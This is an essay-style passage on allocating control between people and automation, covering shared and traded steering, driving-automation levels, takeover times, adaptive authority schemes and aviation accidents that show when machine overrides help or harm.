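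Harel cites leading resilience researchers and includes recovery in his designs, but his advice leaves operators little room for judgement. In his slides, he tells designers to "Stay on the paved road", avoid options where possible, and give each task a single procedure. He also says that operating by rules can eliminate errors. Leveson, who edited a book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods, leaves more room for judgement. She and Thomas distinguish control from obedience, and say that people may have good reason to disregard a command when an unexpected situation requires it. For example, pilots may disobey air traffic control when flight safety requires it.

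Designers keep people in a system partly so that they can improvise in an emergency. Harel reasonably replies that people under pressure tend to do what they have practised in normal conditions. A person who confirms the same warning every day will probably confirm it without thinking on the day it matters. Designers may therefore be relying on improvisation that operators rarely manage. But habit is also a problem for Harel's locks, because a pilot who has always had thrust reversers after landing will expect them even when the software has locked them.

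Enforcement is easiest to justify when no task could require the blocked combination and a sensor can reliably detect it. No treatment requires the Therac-25's beam to be on high while its tray is out, so a permanent lock has no drawback as long as it doesn't depend on the same software that sets the beam. Firefighters, however, may need to attack a fire from both sides, and software can't easily tell when that is the right tactic. It would be better for their equipment to warn each crew of the other's position without blocking the tactic.

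## Should control be shared or handed back and forth?

For most of a task, either the person or the machine could reasonably act, so designers have to decide whether they act together or take turns. Sheridan and Verplank drew this distinction in 1978. In *shared control*, the person and the machine work on the same task at the same time. In *traded control*, they take turns, and each has full control of the task during its turn.

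Driving is a good test case because ordinary cars use both arrangements and drivers get little training in either. One car can even combine them. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes a driver who feels steering help through the wheel while adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead. This driver shares control of the steering with the car but trades control of the speed. The paper doesn't count warnings as shared control, because the driver still does all the steering. It also excludes the computer that keeps an unstable fighter jet in the air, because the pilot could not do that job alone.

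### Two parties on one steering wheel

In *haptic shared control*, a motor applies a turning force to the steering wheel while the driver holds it. It is called "haptic" because the driver feels, through the wheel, which way the system is steering. The steering wheel stays connected to the front wheels, so the driver can follow the motor or resist it. Lane-keeping assistance that nudges the steering wheel is a basic version.

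The total torque on the wheel is the sum of what the driver and the machine apply:

*T* = *T*<sub>driver</sub> + *T*<sub>machine</sub>

A simple model treats each of them as a spring that pulls the wheel towards a preferred angle. If *k* is the stiffness of the spring, *a* is the preferred angle and *θ* is the actual angle, then each torque is *k*(*a* − *θ*). Ignoring the forces from the road, the wheel settles where the two torques cancel out:

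*θ* = (*k*<sub>driver</sub> *a*<sub>driver</sub> + *k*<sub>machine</sub> *a*<sub>machine</sub>) / (*k*<sub>driver</sub> + *k*<sub>machine</sub>)

The wheel's angle is an average of the driver's target and the machine's, weighted by stiffness. Suppose the driver wants to turn the wheel 10 degrees left to avoid a pothole, while the motor pulls it towards straight ahead. If the driver's grip is three times as stiff as the motor, the wheel settles at 7.5 degrees. To reach 10 degrees, the driver has to push harder. If the motor's stiffness is 0.2 newton metres per degree, holding the wheel there takes 2 newton metres, roughly like hanging a one-kilogram bag from the rim.

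Averaging the driver's and the machine's steering is harmless when the two nearly agree. But suppose there is a fallen branch in the road, and the driver steers 10 degrees left while the machine steers 10 degrees right. If both hold the wheel with equal stiffness, the car heads straight for the branch, although either plan alone would have avoided it. Overtaking can cause a similar conflict if the software starts to change lanes when the driver means to stay in lane. Software can try to infer what the driver wants, but it will sometimes guess wrong.

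The designer's main choice is how stiff to make the motor. A stiffer motor gives more help to a driver who isn't paying attention, but is harder to overrule when it is wrong. Traded control is the extreme case, in which either the driver's stiffness or the motor's is zero.

### The horse and its rider

The stiffness can change during a journey. In the NASA report *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) propose that vehicles should behave somewhat like horses. They compare a cyclist in a crowded park, who has to stop to read a map, with a mounted policeman, who can look around and talk to people as he rides because the horse avoids trees and pedestrians by itself.

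The policeman still knows what the horse is doing because he feels its movements through the saddle and reins. With a *tight rein*, the rider controls the horse closely, as in dressage. With a *loose rein*, the horse chooses more of its own path for a while. A horse that is unsure where to go may slow down and try to get the rider's attention. In a vehicle, the driver would feel what the automation was doing through an active joystick or steering wheel, and could grip it more firmly to take closer control. The vehicle would also monitor how engaged the driver was and bring itself to a safe state if the driver became incapacitated.

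Later prototypes turned the tight and loose reins into two driving modes. In the formula, loosening the reins gives the machine more of the weight. This avoids the abrupt change from full automation to none. But the driver has to know how loose the reins are, so the design doesn't eliminate mode errors.

Flemisch and colleagues warn that horse riding takes training and vigilance, and that engineers may not be able to build anything as intelligent as a horse. De Winter is more critical, pointing out that riding is dangerous and that engineers can't learn from the metaphor how to achieve the smooth cooperation it describes. That seems a fair criticism of the metaphor as a specification, but the metaphor is still a useful reminder that a machine can signal uncertainty gradually, through touch, before it needs to sound an alarm.

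### What the driving levels say

SAE International, an engineering association, defines the six levels usually used to describe automated cars. The levels set out what the car does and what a person must still do.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
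| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road and steps in at once if necessary |
| 3 | Drives and watches the road in certain conditions | May do something else, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and can reach a safe state by itself | Doesn't have to take over in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Doesn't have to drive at all |

A car with a higher level of automation can't necessarily handle more roads. A level 4 shuttle may be able to drive on only one street, while a level 2 car may cope with most of a country's motorways as long as somebody is watching. The levels also don't separate sharing control from trading it, because a level 2 car can share the steering with the driver through the wheel or do all of it until the driver intervenes.

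Level 3 is the purest form of traded control. The driver may be reading when the car signals for a takeover, so the car has to detect that it is nearing its limits early enough for the driver to resume control. When Mercedes-Benz introduced a level 3 system, it worked only on certain stretches of motorway, at up to 60 km/h, and could give 10 seconds' notice. At 60 km/h, a car covers about 167 metres in 10 seconds.

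### How quickly do drivers take over?

*Takeover time* runs from the request, or from an event that calls for a response, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. In between, the driver has to notice the signal, understand it, choose a response and get their hands and feet into position. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 120 km/h covers about 91 metres in that time.

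Much of this range reflects what the experiments asked people to do. In one, participants braked an average of 0.87 seconds after seeing a large red stop sign. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, which left them little reason to hurry.

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to estimate how each condition affects the time. In its reference case, a car at level 3 or above makes an urgent request with a sound, and the driver is looking at a fixed screen and doesn't have to consider other traffic. Each row below changes one condition from the reference case.

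| Condition | Estimated average time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Reference case | 2.15 |
| Level 2 automation | 1.62 |
| Vibration as well as sound | 1.80 |
| No visual task | 1.95 |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 |
| No sound | 2.66 |
| Device in the driver's hand | 2.71 |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 |
| Low urgency | 3.43 |

Holding a device adds more than half a second to the time drivers need to take back control, which supports the researchers' advice to mount screens in the car and forbid handheld ones where urgent takeover requests are possible. But urgency has the largest effect. Drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, and they may use the extra time well, such as by checking their mirrors or adjusting their seat.

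A fast takeover can be less safe than a slow one. A driver who swerves after one second without checking the next lane has a shorter takeover time than one who looks first and steers after three. Several of the studies found quick responses that involved dangerously hard braking or steering, especially when drivers had little time or a heavy mental workload. Zhang and colleagues measured only how soon people responded, and recommend giving drivers more time instead of trying to make them faster.

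The averages also hide the drivers most likely to crash. Response times varied much more in conditions with longer averages (a correlation of 0.82), and the averages usually excluded drivers who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. An earlier review said 10 seconds' notice seemed adequate, but Zhang and colleagues decline to derive a safe limit from their data. That is sensible, because notice that is long enough for the average driver would not help one who has fallen asleep.

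### Does sharing avoid the pitfalls?

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink developed their article from debates they had staged for students over about ten years. De Winter begins with six pitfalls of automation: lost awareness, fading skill, uneven workload, overreliance, taking more risks because the machine helps, and refusing to use the machine when it would help.

Abbink blames these pitfalls mainly on trading control. Airline pilots can manage with traded control because they have long training, a colleague beside them and usually more time to react. Drivers have none of these advantages. If they instead share control, by keeping their hands on a steering wheel that pushes back, they can feel what the automation is about to do, correct it without switching it off and stay in practice. As evidence, he cites a simulator experiment in which the sensors failed without warning just before a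 curve. Drivers sharing control stayed on the road, while all those using traded control drove off it.

De Winter replies that this was an extremely unlucky combination of events. He also thinks the everyday benefits of sharing are small. In one experiment on a narrow road, drivers strayed an average of 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane without help and 7.4 centimetres with it. But they also drove faster with help, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7. This raises the energy of a crash by about 15%, which seems a poor trade for staying 1.3 centimetres closer to the centre. In the same experiment, weakening the guidance gradually above a certain speed remedied the problem.

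He also doubts that sharing preserves skill, since studies of learning suggest that physically guiding someone's movements can stop them from learning properly. It is hard to know how much skill matters here. In an old laboratory experiment, people who returned to a tracking task after one or two years did worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. That would be reassuring for a pilot who has time for a simulator session, but much less so for a driver who has 10 seconds to take over.

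De Winter's strongest numbers come from a simulator study of emergency steering. He supposes that the software avoids a pedestrian in 99% of emergencies and steers into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. For 1,000 emergencies, he calculates 10 collisions if the software steers alone, 55 if it shares control and guides the driver strongly, and 228 if it guides the driver weakly. Sharing control leads to more collisions because the driver's hesitation or mistaken steering also affects the outcome. These figures depend on software that never fails in the 99%, and on a situation where people are often too slow. They are a reason to let a machine act alone in some emergencies, but they are little help in deciding who should steer for the rest of the journey.

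Petermeijer finds gaps in both arguments. Abbink's main claim, that a driver with hands on the wheel also stays mentally engaged, has little evidence, and a driver could easily hold the wheel while thinking about something else. De Winter treats human error as the cause of nearly all accidents, although the law makes drivers responsible for what happens as long as the car works as designed. Petermeijer also describes one of the few direct comparisons of shared and traded control, in which the same software steered a car uncomfortably close to a parked one on a test track. With traded control, drivers took over and so switched the automation off, while with shared control they had to push against the wheel. The drivers preferred shared control.

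De Winter and colleagues hypothesise that the choice between shared and traded control depends on how complex the surroundings are. They suggest that traded control suits simple roads where the car can warn the driver well in advance, and shared control suits places where the car's limits are harder to predict. In the busiest streets, even shared control may have to be switched off. Their curves of performance against complexity are illustrative and not based on data.

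Abbink accepts traded control once manufacturers take responsibility for what their automation does, so the disagreement is mainly about cars whose drivers must watch the road all the time. For those cars, his argument for shared control is persuasive, because a driver who must always be ready gains little from letting go of the wheel. But the long-term benefits he expects still need testing in ordinary driving.

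### Should designers skip the middle?

In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) argue that designers should avoid intermediate levels of automation. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, people keep active control of a task until a machine can do all of it with perfect reliability, and then the machine takes over completely. They consider the intermediate levels the worst option because of the monitoring and takeover problems Bainbridge described.

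In the meantime, Young and Stanton would use the same sensors to inform drivers. Adaptive cruise control, for example, was partly a response to rear-end collisions, which happen because drivers find it hard to judge how fast they are approaching the car ahead. A car could display the gap or warn that it is shrinking, and leave the driver to brake and accelerate. Better brake lights might help too. Young and Stanton do not object to automating small parts of a task that need little conscious thought, such as traction control.

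The principle is appealing as advice about level 3, but perfect reliability is too strict a condition because no driver meets it. Young and Stanton cite modelling in which automated cars only slightly safer than people save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. If that is right, waiting for perfection would also lead to deaths. It is also unclear whether the principle rules out haptic shared control. Young and Stanton say in their summary that anything between human and automatic control causes problems, yet they favour technology that supports a driver who stays in charge, and they list the Delft debate among the work supporting their view.

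They also expected that full automation of driving, without a human fallback, would take several decades. Driverless taxis have since avoided the problem in another way, by automating all of the driving within a limited area. Nobody in the car has to take over, even though the same car could not drive everywhere. The boundary between full automation and human driving can therefore be the edge of a city district, and it can move outwards street by street.

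### Who helps a car without a driver?

Most driver assistance on sale in 2026 is at level 1 or 2, so the driver still has to watch the road. Driverless taxis operate at level 4 in parts of several cities, and their passengers take no part in the driving, but people still help remotely. The US company Waymo says its cars can send a question to remote staff about a confusing scene, such as a closed lane. The staff answer or suggest a path, and the car's software determines how to use the response and continues to drive.

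This resembles the robot that Fong described in 2001, which sent its operator a picture and asked whether it could pass an obstacle. Asking a remote person a question is safer than asking them to steer, because video delay matters less when the car can wait. The helper also doesn't need to have followed the traffic beforehand if the question is clear.

Remote help can become overloaded when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but some sent requests for staff to confirm, and the company said afterwards that the backlog of requests had added to congestion. An allocation of control that works for one car and one helper can fail for a fleet, so designers have to plan for peak demand as well as average demand.

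### Who should trigger the change?

Either the person or the machine can start a transfer of control. In *adaptable* automation, the person chooses how much the machine does, for example by pressing a button. In *adaptive* automation, the machine changes its own role. It might do so when the car reaches a certain location, such as the end of a motorway, when a crash is imminent, or when the driver shows signs of distraction.

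If the person decides when control changes hands, they may be too busy to ask for help, or may have lost track of the situation and not know that they need it. If the machine decides, it can misjudge the person's state, and any change it makes can lead to a mode error. As a compromise, the machine can propose a change for the person to accept, but this gives the person a question to answer when they are already busy.

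*Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) observes that few systems in which either party can shift control are based on evidence about when people need or accept a change. The takeover studies provide some indirect evidence. Drivers responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, and about a second faster the second time they had to take over. These results favour changing control at predictable points and letting people practise, whoever triggers the change. A proper comparison would give two groups the same automation and tasks, let one group choose when control changes and the machine choose for the other, and record the quality of the work after each change as well as its speed.

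Some adaptive schemes have been tested. *Prescribing Partnership* describes one that moves the boundary between specialist and AI according to how uncertain the AI is and how critical the task is. In tests on clinical coding, which turns medical records into standard codes, the system scored 0.82 against 0.74 on a measure that accounts for both missed and wrong codes, and effort fell by 45%. This suggests uncertainty can be a useful trigger for moving the boundary, but it doesn't show whether specialists would have done as well by deciding for themselves when to move it.

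### A proposal for moving authority

The Dynamic Authority Reversal framework is a more ambitious adaptive scheme. Frimpong, Tawk and Mamuti presented it at a conference in *Human AI Handovers* (2025), and *Human–AI Handovers* (2026) develops it further. It has four states: a person leads and the AI advises, the AI leads and a person monitors, both must agree under a written procedure, or either has called a halt. Four kinds of signal can change the state: evidence that the AI performs better, a need for human judgement about the context, excessive risk, and a legal or ethical constraint.

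The framework's main example is a hospital that screens chest X-rays for pneumonia. At first, a radiologist decides every case. An audit of 500 cases then finds that the AI is 8% more accurate on routine images where its confidence is above 0.95. The AI now leads on those images, and its diagnosis goes on record unless the radiologist overrides it within 60 seconds. Later, the AI is 97% confident about a patient whose records show unusual past symptoms. A detector flags the case as unlike the AI's training data, the process halts, and the radiologist takes over.

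Two safeguards are meant to keep authority from moving too often or staying too long in one place. The first is a gap between the thresholds for gaining and losing authority. For example, the AI might need a lead of 0.07 on the chosen measure of performance to take over, but keep its role until the lead falls below 0.03. Engineers call this gap *hysteresis*, and thermostats use it to avoid switching on and off too often. The second is a timer that forces a human review after a set period. A log records every change, its cause and who was in charge.

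The gap works only if accuracy is measured over enough cases. If the AI and the radiologist are both right about 90% of the time and err independently, chance typically shifts the measured difference between them by about 2 percentage points over 500 cases, but by about 4 over 100. With only 100 cases, noise could therefore move authority back and forth despite the gap.

Nobody appears to have tested the framework. The 2025 paper contains no data, and the 2026 version sets out ten propositions for others to test and says field experiments are still needed. The earlier paper says that companies that keep such a log typically get better audit ratings, which reads like a finding but is one of its untested propositions.

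The first of the ten propositions is that moving authority to whoever is better at the time will beat any fixed arrangement. This would follow if handovers caused no delay or errors and the system always recognised the better party. But the driving studies show that people need time to return to a task and may do it badly when they return. In the X-ray example, a radiologist who is busy with another patient for 60 seconds has approved the AI's diagnosis without seeing it, just as an overloaded air traffic controller would at level 6 of the older automation scale. The log would still record that the radiologist was monitoring.

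## When should a machine be able to overrule a person?

A radiologist who has 60 seconds to object can at least stop the machine in principle. Deciding who should have control is harder when a machine acts against what a person is doing at that moment, for instance by pulling up an aircraft that its pilot is steering towards the ground. Such a machine can err by blocking a correct human action or by yielding to a wrong one, including a failure to act by someone who is unconscious or confused.

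Reducing one error usually increases the other. Software that never overrules anyone can't block a good decision, but it will follow an unconscious pilot into a mountain. Suppose the software has detected a danger, and *p* is the probability that the person will fail to avoid it. An accident costs *L* and a needless takeover costs *H*. If a takeover always prevents the accident, the machine should act when

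*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

If an accident would be 99 times as bad as a needless takeover, the machine should act once *p*, the probability of an accident if it doesn't act, exceeds 1%. If the two are equally bad, *p* has to exceed 50%. Designers rarely know these numbers exactly, but the calculation helps explain why some overrides have saved lives and others have caused crashes.

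### Air France 296 and the pilot who pulled back

In an Airbus A320, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers also keep the aircraft within safe limits, a function called *flight envelope protection*. One limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the computers don't let it exceed a set maximum, however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick.

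On 26 June 1988, an A320 with 136 people on board made a low pass at an air show in Habsheim, France. The crew had planned to fly at 100 feet but descended to about 30, losing speed with the engines idling. The pilots applied full power, but jet engines take several seconds to speed up from idle, and the aircraft hit trees beyond the runway. Three people died. The official investigation blamed the low height, low speed, idling engines and late use of power. It found that the automation had worked as designed, which the captain disputed.

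Harel, in *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, reports this finding but draws a different lesson. In his reading, the automation took the lead too early and kept the pilot from handling the situation. He concludes that a system should obey its operators unless it faces an immediate hazard. (He calls the system the autopilot, although the captain was flying by hand.)

The official account is more convincing. The aircraft was already close to the largest angle its wing could sustain, so it might well have stalled if the computer had carried out the captain's command. Giving the captain more authority wouldn't have made the engines respond sooner either. Harel's own exception for immediate danger also seems to apply, because the aircraft was at 30 feet with trees ahead. The protection could still have contributed, since a crew that trusts software to prevent a stall may fly lower and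 slower than it otherwise would.

### Air France 447 and the machine that let go

Twenty-one years later, the crew of Air France flight 447 lost this kind of protection after ice blocked the speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers also withdrew the protection against stalls because they no longer had reliable airspeeds. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It fell for more than three minutes, and all 228 people on board died.

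French investigators found that the crew never recognised the stall, although a warning had sounded. The warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the sensor data. If the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning could start again.

In this case the machine yielded to a wrong action. Harel suggests that automation might do better than an overwhelmed crew, and that pilots should at least be able to make it take back control. But the autopilot had disconnected because it lacked reliable airspeeds, which a command from the crew wouldn't have supplied. A more limited takeover might have worked, with software holding the nose angle and thrust steady. That doesn't require an airspeed and is roughly what pilots learn to do when their speed readings fail. The readings recovered within about a minute.

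### The 737 MAX and one bad sensor

The automatic trim software on the Boeing 737 MAX also had bad data, but it could still override the pilots. It lowered the nose when a single sensor reported too large an angle of attack. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain raised the nose more than 20 times, and the software kept lowering it again five seconds after each correction. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

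Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could stop its flight-control software from overriding them by disconnecting the electric trim with two switches. The day before Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, another crew had done this on the same aircraft, with the same fault, and landed safely. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also used the switches, in March 2019. This cancelled the override, but they could not undo its effects because they were flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the manual trim wheel. They switched the electric trim back on, the software lowered the nose again, and all 157 people on board died.

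Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. US investigators objected that this assumption did not adequately allow for the other alarms the same fault would set off. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues describe in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* how regulators responded by asking standards committees to include human reactions in aircraft safety assessment. The industry had no established guide to checking whether crews would react as designers expected.

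Boeing then changed the software so that it compares two sensors and doesn't activate if they disagree. It now acts only once per event, and it can't move the tail surface further than a pilot can counteract by pulling on the control column.

### Two orders at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a DHL cargo plane were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the two aircraft's collision avoidance systems issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the DHL plane to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed their collision avoidance system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

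German investigators named two immediate causes: the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against the machine's advice. They also found the rules on using these systems incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller was working alone and didn't know what the machines had advised.

There was a case for giving the machines priority here, even if the controller's order was reasonable. They coordinated their advice to the two aircraft, so a pilot who disobeyed could endanger the other crew. Neither machine could make its pilot comply. International rules now require pilots to follow the collision avoidance system when it conflicts with a controller. An autopilot could also fly the manoeuvre itself, and SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs* contains European requirements for this.

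### Waiting until the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost their sense of direction, are concentrating on a target or have blacked out under high acceleration. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which don't help an unconscious pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system acts at the last instant, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also override the system.

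Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that its designers wanted the system first to do no harm, second not to impede the pilot, and third to avoid collisions. Ranking collision avoidance below not impeding the pilot makes sense because pilots can switch the system off if it annoys them, and they then lose its protection.

To find out how late the system could act, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. The designers measured the time between that point and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. They call this interval the *nuisance budget*. A recovery that starts within it doesn't feel premature, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

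Waiting therefore raises *p*. Ten seconds before impact, most pilots diving at the ground know what they are doing. By the last second or two, nearly all the pilots who were going to pull up have done so, and most of the rest are disoriented or unconscious. A pilot's failure to pull up by then is evidence about their condition that the system can use without measuring the condition directly.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who cared most about avoiding false alarms. The pilots also liked two arrows on the display that move together as a takeover approaches. The researchers warn that pilots could use these arrows to fly closer to the ground than before, which would offset some of the safety the system adds.

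Testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure before the system entered service, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. The Air Force Research Laboratory credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, the last of them in July 2020. By December 2026 it had saved 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, cited in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is adding the system to its own F-16s, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to install it on two types of aircraft.

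These counts come from organisations that developed the system, and they don't include needless pull-ups. But some of the saves are hard to dispute. In one, a student pilot lost consciousness and came round when the aircraft was already recovering.

### The same idea in a light aircraft

LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, set out how small civilian planes could get a similar system. An ordinary autopilot usually pulls less than 2 g. At the same speed and dive angle, a 2 g pull-up loses about four times as much height as a 5 g one, because only the force beyond 1 g bends the path upwards. A gentler system therefore has to begin its pull-up earlier, when more pilots would still have acted themselves. It helps that light aircraft fly more slowly than fighters, and early flight tests suggest that giving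 the software several escape routes helps too.

LeClair and colleagues separate needless takeovers from harmful ones. A needless pull-up is merely a nuisance if the aircraft stays safe without anyone intervening, but it is a hazard if the pilot has to intervene to prevent an accident. The 737 MAX software failed this test because a false reading led to a crash unless the crew responded correctly and quickly.

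Needless takeovers matter if there are enough of them, even when each is only a nuisance. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports that a NASA system tuned for light aircraft had a protection rate of 98.5% in more than 60,000 simulated situations. On more than 8,000 recorded flights, totalling over 3,000 hours, the same system would have taken over needlessly on more than 30% of flights, especially near airports.

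That is at least 2,400 flights with needless takeovers. At the US rate of about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours of general aviation, 3,000 hours would include 0.03 fatal accidents from all causes. So even if the system prevented all fatal accidents, it would take over needlessly on about 80,000 flights for each one it prevented. By the formula, a fatal accident would have to be about 80,000 times as bad as a needless takeover to justify this version. Hook and colleagues conclude that it needs more tuning. LeClair and colleagues report few needless activations in 53 test flights with NASA software, so better results seem possible, but 53 flights is a small sample.

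### Two conscious pilots and Autoland

Garmin's Emergency Autoland can take over a small aircraft, choose an airport, fly there and land. The inspiration was a 1999 accident in which a business jet flew on for hours with an unresponsive crew and then crashed. Pilots or passengers can start Autoland with a button, and it can also start automatically.

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Garmin's Autoland system came on automatically, announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and landed the aircraft near Denver. Garmin called it the first start-to-finish use of Autoland in a real emergency, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

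The announcement was wrong, because both pilots were conscious and had chosen to leave the system on. Their company's chief executive said they did so because of cloud, mountains, ice, an unexplained loss of pressure and a system that they could only accept or cancel as a whole. They were ready to take control if anything went wrong.

The Air Current reports that some people praised the pilots and others condemned them. The critics can point to the aircraft's manual, which limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. But US rules let a pilot in command depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires, and the company relied on this. King Air Magazine describes the system as suitable for other emergencies too. The FAA said it was investigating.

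The restriction exists because Garmin and the FAA had assumed that nobody on board could fly. Autoland therefore only had to meet a lower standard of reliability than the automatic landing systems on airliners. Suppose, using invented figures, that it lands safely 95% of the time. That is far better than the perhaps 5% chance of survival passengers would have if their only pilot had passed out, but worse than a healthy crew who would land safely by hand 99% of the time.

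The King Air's pilots weren't in either position. They had masks on, but a crew that has just lost cabin pressure can't be sure its judgement is unaffected, and the weather and terrain made flying by hand riskier than usual. Leaving Autoland on was defensible, but the good outcome is only weak evidence of that, because one landing isn't enough to estimate how often the system would fail.

The design served conscious pilots poorly. They could talk only on the emergency radio frequency unless they cancelled Autoland, and the manual didn't mention that the system can't abandon a landing and try again. Garmin had kept the radio controls simple so that frightened passengers would leave the flight controls alone. It could let pilots confirm that they are conscious and then use the radio freely while Autoland keeps flying. Garmin says it is studying the event for possible improvements.

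### A rule based on time

Harel proposes a general rule that control should pass from the person to the machine when the predicted time to an accident gets too short. Before that point, in what he calls the *controller envelope*, the person leads, while the machine handles routine work, warns about hazards and may restrict the system to a safe mode. After it, in the *protection envelope*, the machine leads and overrides the person's commands.

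In his example, a system normally runs at 10 to 40 °C and becomes dangerous above 80 °C. The temperature is 35 °C and rising by 2 °C a minute, so the time left is

(80 − 35) / 2 = 22.5 minutes.

Harel also sets a warning limit of 60 °C and a takeover limit of 70 °C.

| Temperature | Time until it is reached | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 12.5 minutes | The machine warns the operator |
| 70 °C | 17.5 minutes | The machine takes over |
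| 80 °C | 22.5 minutes | The system becomes dangerous |

An operator who relies on the warning has five minutes to solve the problem, and the machine then has another five. The rule's advantage is that both the person and the machine can check a temperature and a clock, while neither can easily tell whether the operator is too confused to continue.

But the prediction assumes a steady rise. In a chemical reactor, heat can speed up the reaction that produces it. Suppose the rate starts at 2 °C a minute and increases by 0.4 every minute. After *t* minutes, the temperature is

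35 + 2*t* + 0.2*t*².

It reaches 80 °C after 10.8 minutes, less than half the predicted time. The operator gets the warning after 7.2 minutes and loses control after 9.1, which leaves the machine about 1.7 minutes instead of five.

The machine could instead keep recalculating and take over when its prediction falls below five minutes. It would then act after 6.6 minutes, with about 4.2 minutes actually left. This is better, but the temperature would be only 57 °C, so the operator would lose control before the 60 °C warning. The warning, like the takeover, has to depend on predicted time.

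Sensor errors add to the problem. If the thermometer reads 5 °C too low, the machine takes over at a true temperature of 75 °C, with 2.5 minutes left at the original rate. Small random errors matter even more when the software estimates the rate. With two readings a minute apart, each accurate to half a degree, a true rate of 2 °C per minute could appear as anything from 1 to 3, so the predicted time could be anywhere from 15 to 45 minutes. Readings ten minutes apart would narrow that range to between 21 and 24 minutes, but in the accelerating case ten minutes is nearly all the time available.

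If measurements such as temperature and pressure predict different times, Harel would use the shortest, to be on the safe side. This makes the machine less likely to yield to a person for too long, but more likely to take over needlessly, because a single faulty sensor can trigger a takeover. On the 737 MAX, the faulty sensor indicated a stall and the other did not, so the more alarming reading was wrong. The more alarming reading can also be right, as it was on Aeroperú flight 603 in 1996. Maintenance staff had left tape over the ports that the altimeters relied on, and the altimeters showed thousands of feet while a separate warning system correctly reported that the aircraft was too low. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 70 people on board.

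Suppose a sensor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 flights and misses a real danger once in 1,000, and that sensors fail independently.

| Takeover rule | False alarms per million flights | Misses per million dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | About 2,000 | 1 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 | About 2,000 |
| At least two of three sensors | About 3 | About 3 |

A third sensor reduces both errors at once, which changing the limit can't do. The calculation fails if one cause affects all the sensors, as ice did on Air France flight 447.

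### When is an override justified?

The formula and the accidents together suggest what designers should establish before letting a machine overrule someone:

1. By the time the machine acts, a capable person would almost certainly have acted already. Auto GCAS meets this condition by waiting.
2. No single fault can trigger the takeover, including one that affects several sensors.
3. People can survive a needless takeover without having to do anything clever. Otherwise *H* is nearly as large as *L*, and the machine needs much stronger evidence.
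4. The machine can actually do better in the conditions that trigger it. The formula assumed that a takeover always works, which an autopilot without reliable airspeeds can't promise.
5. The takeover ends in a state that somebody can handle. Auto GCAS hands back an aircraft that is climbing away from the ground, whereas flight 447's autopilot handed over an aircraft with unreliable instruments.
6. Everyone affected knows whose order takes priority, including people elsewhere, such as the other crew at Überlingen.

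These conditions favour narrow overrides for familiar dangers and give little support for a machine that takes charge whenever a situation looks abnormal. Neogi and colleagues cite data on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. The data include only successes, so they don't show how often improvisation fails. But a machine that took over in the cases without a procedure would also have had to handle the malfunction without one.

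### Letting the person cancel

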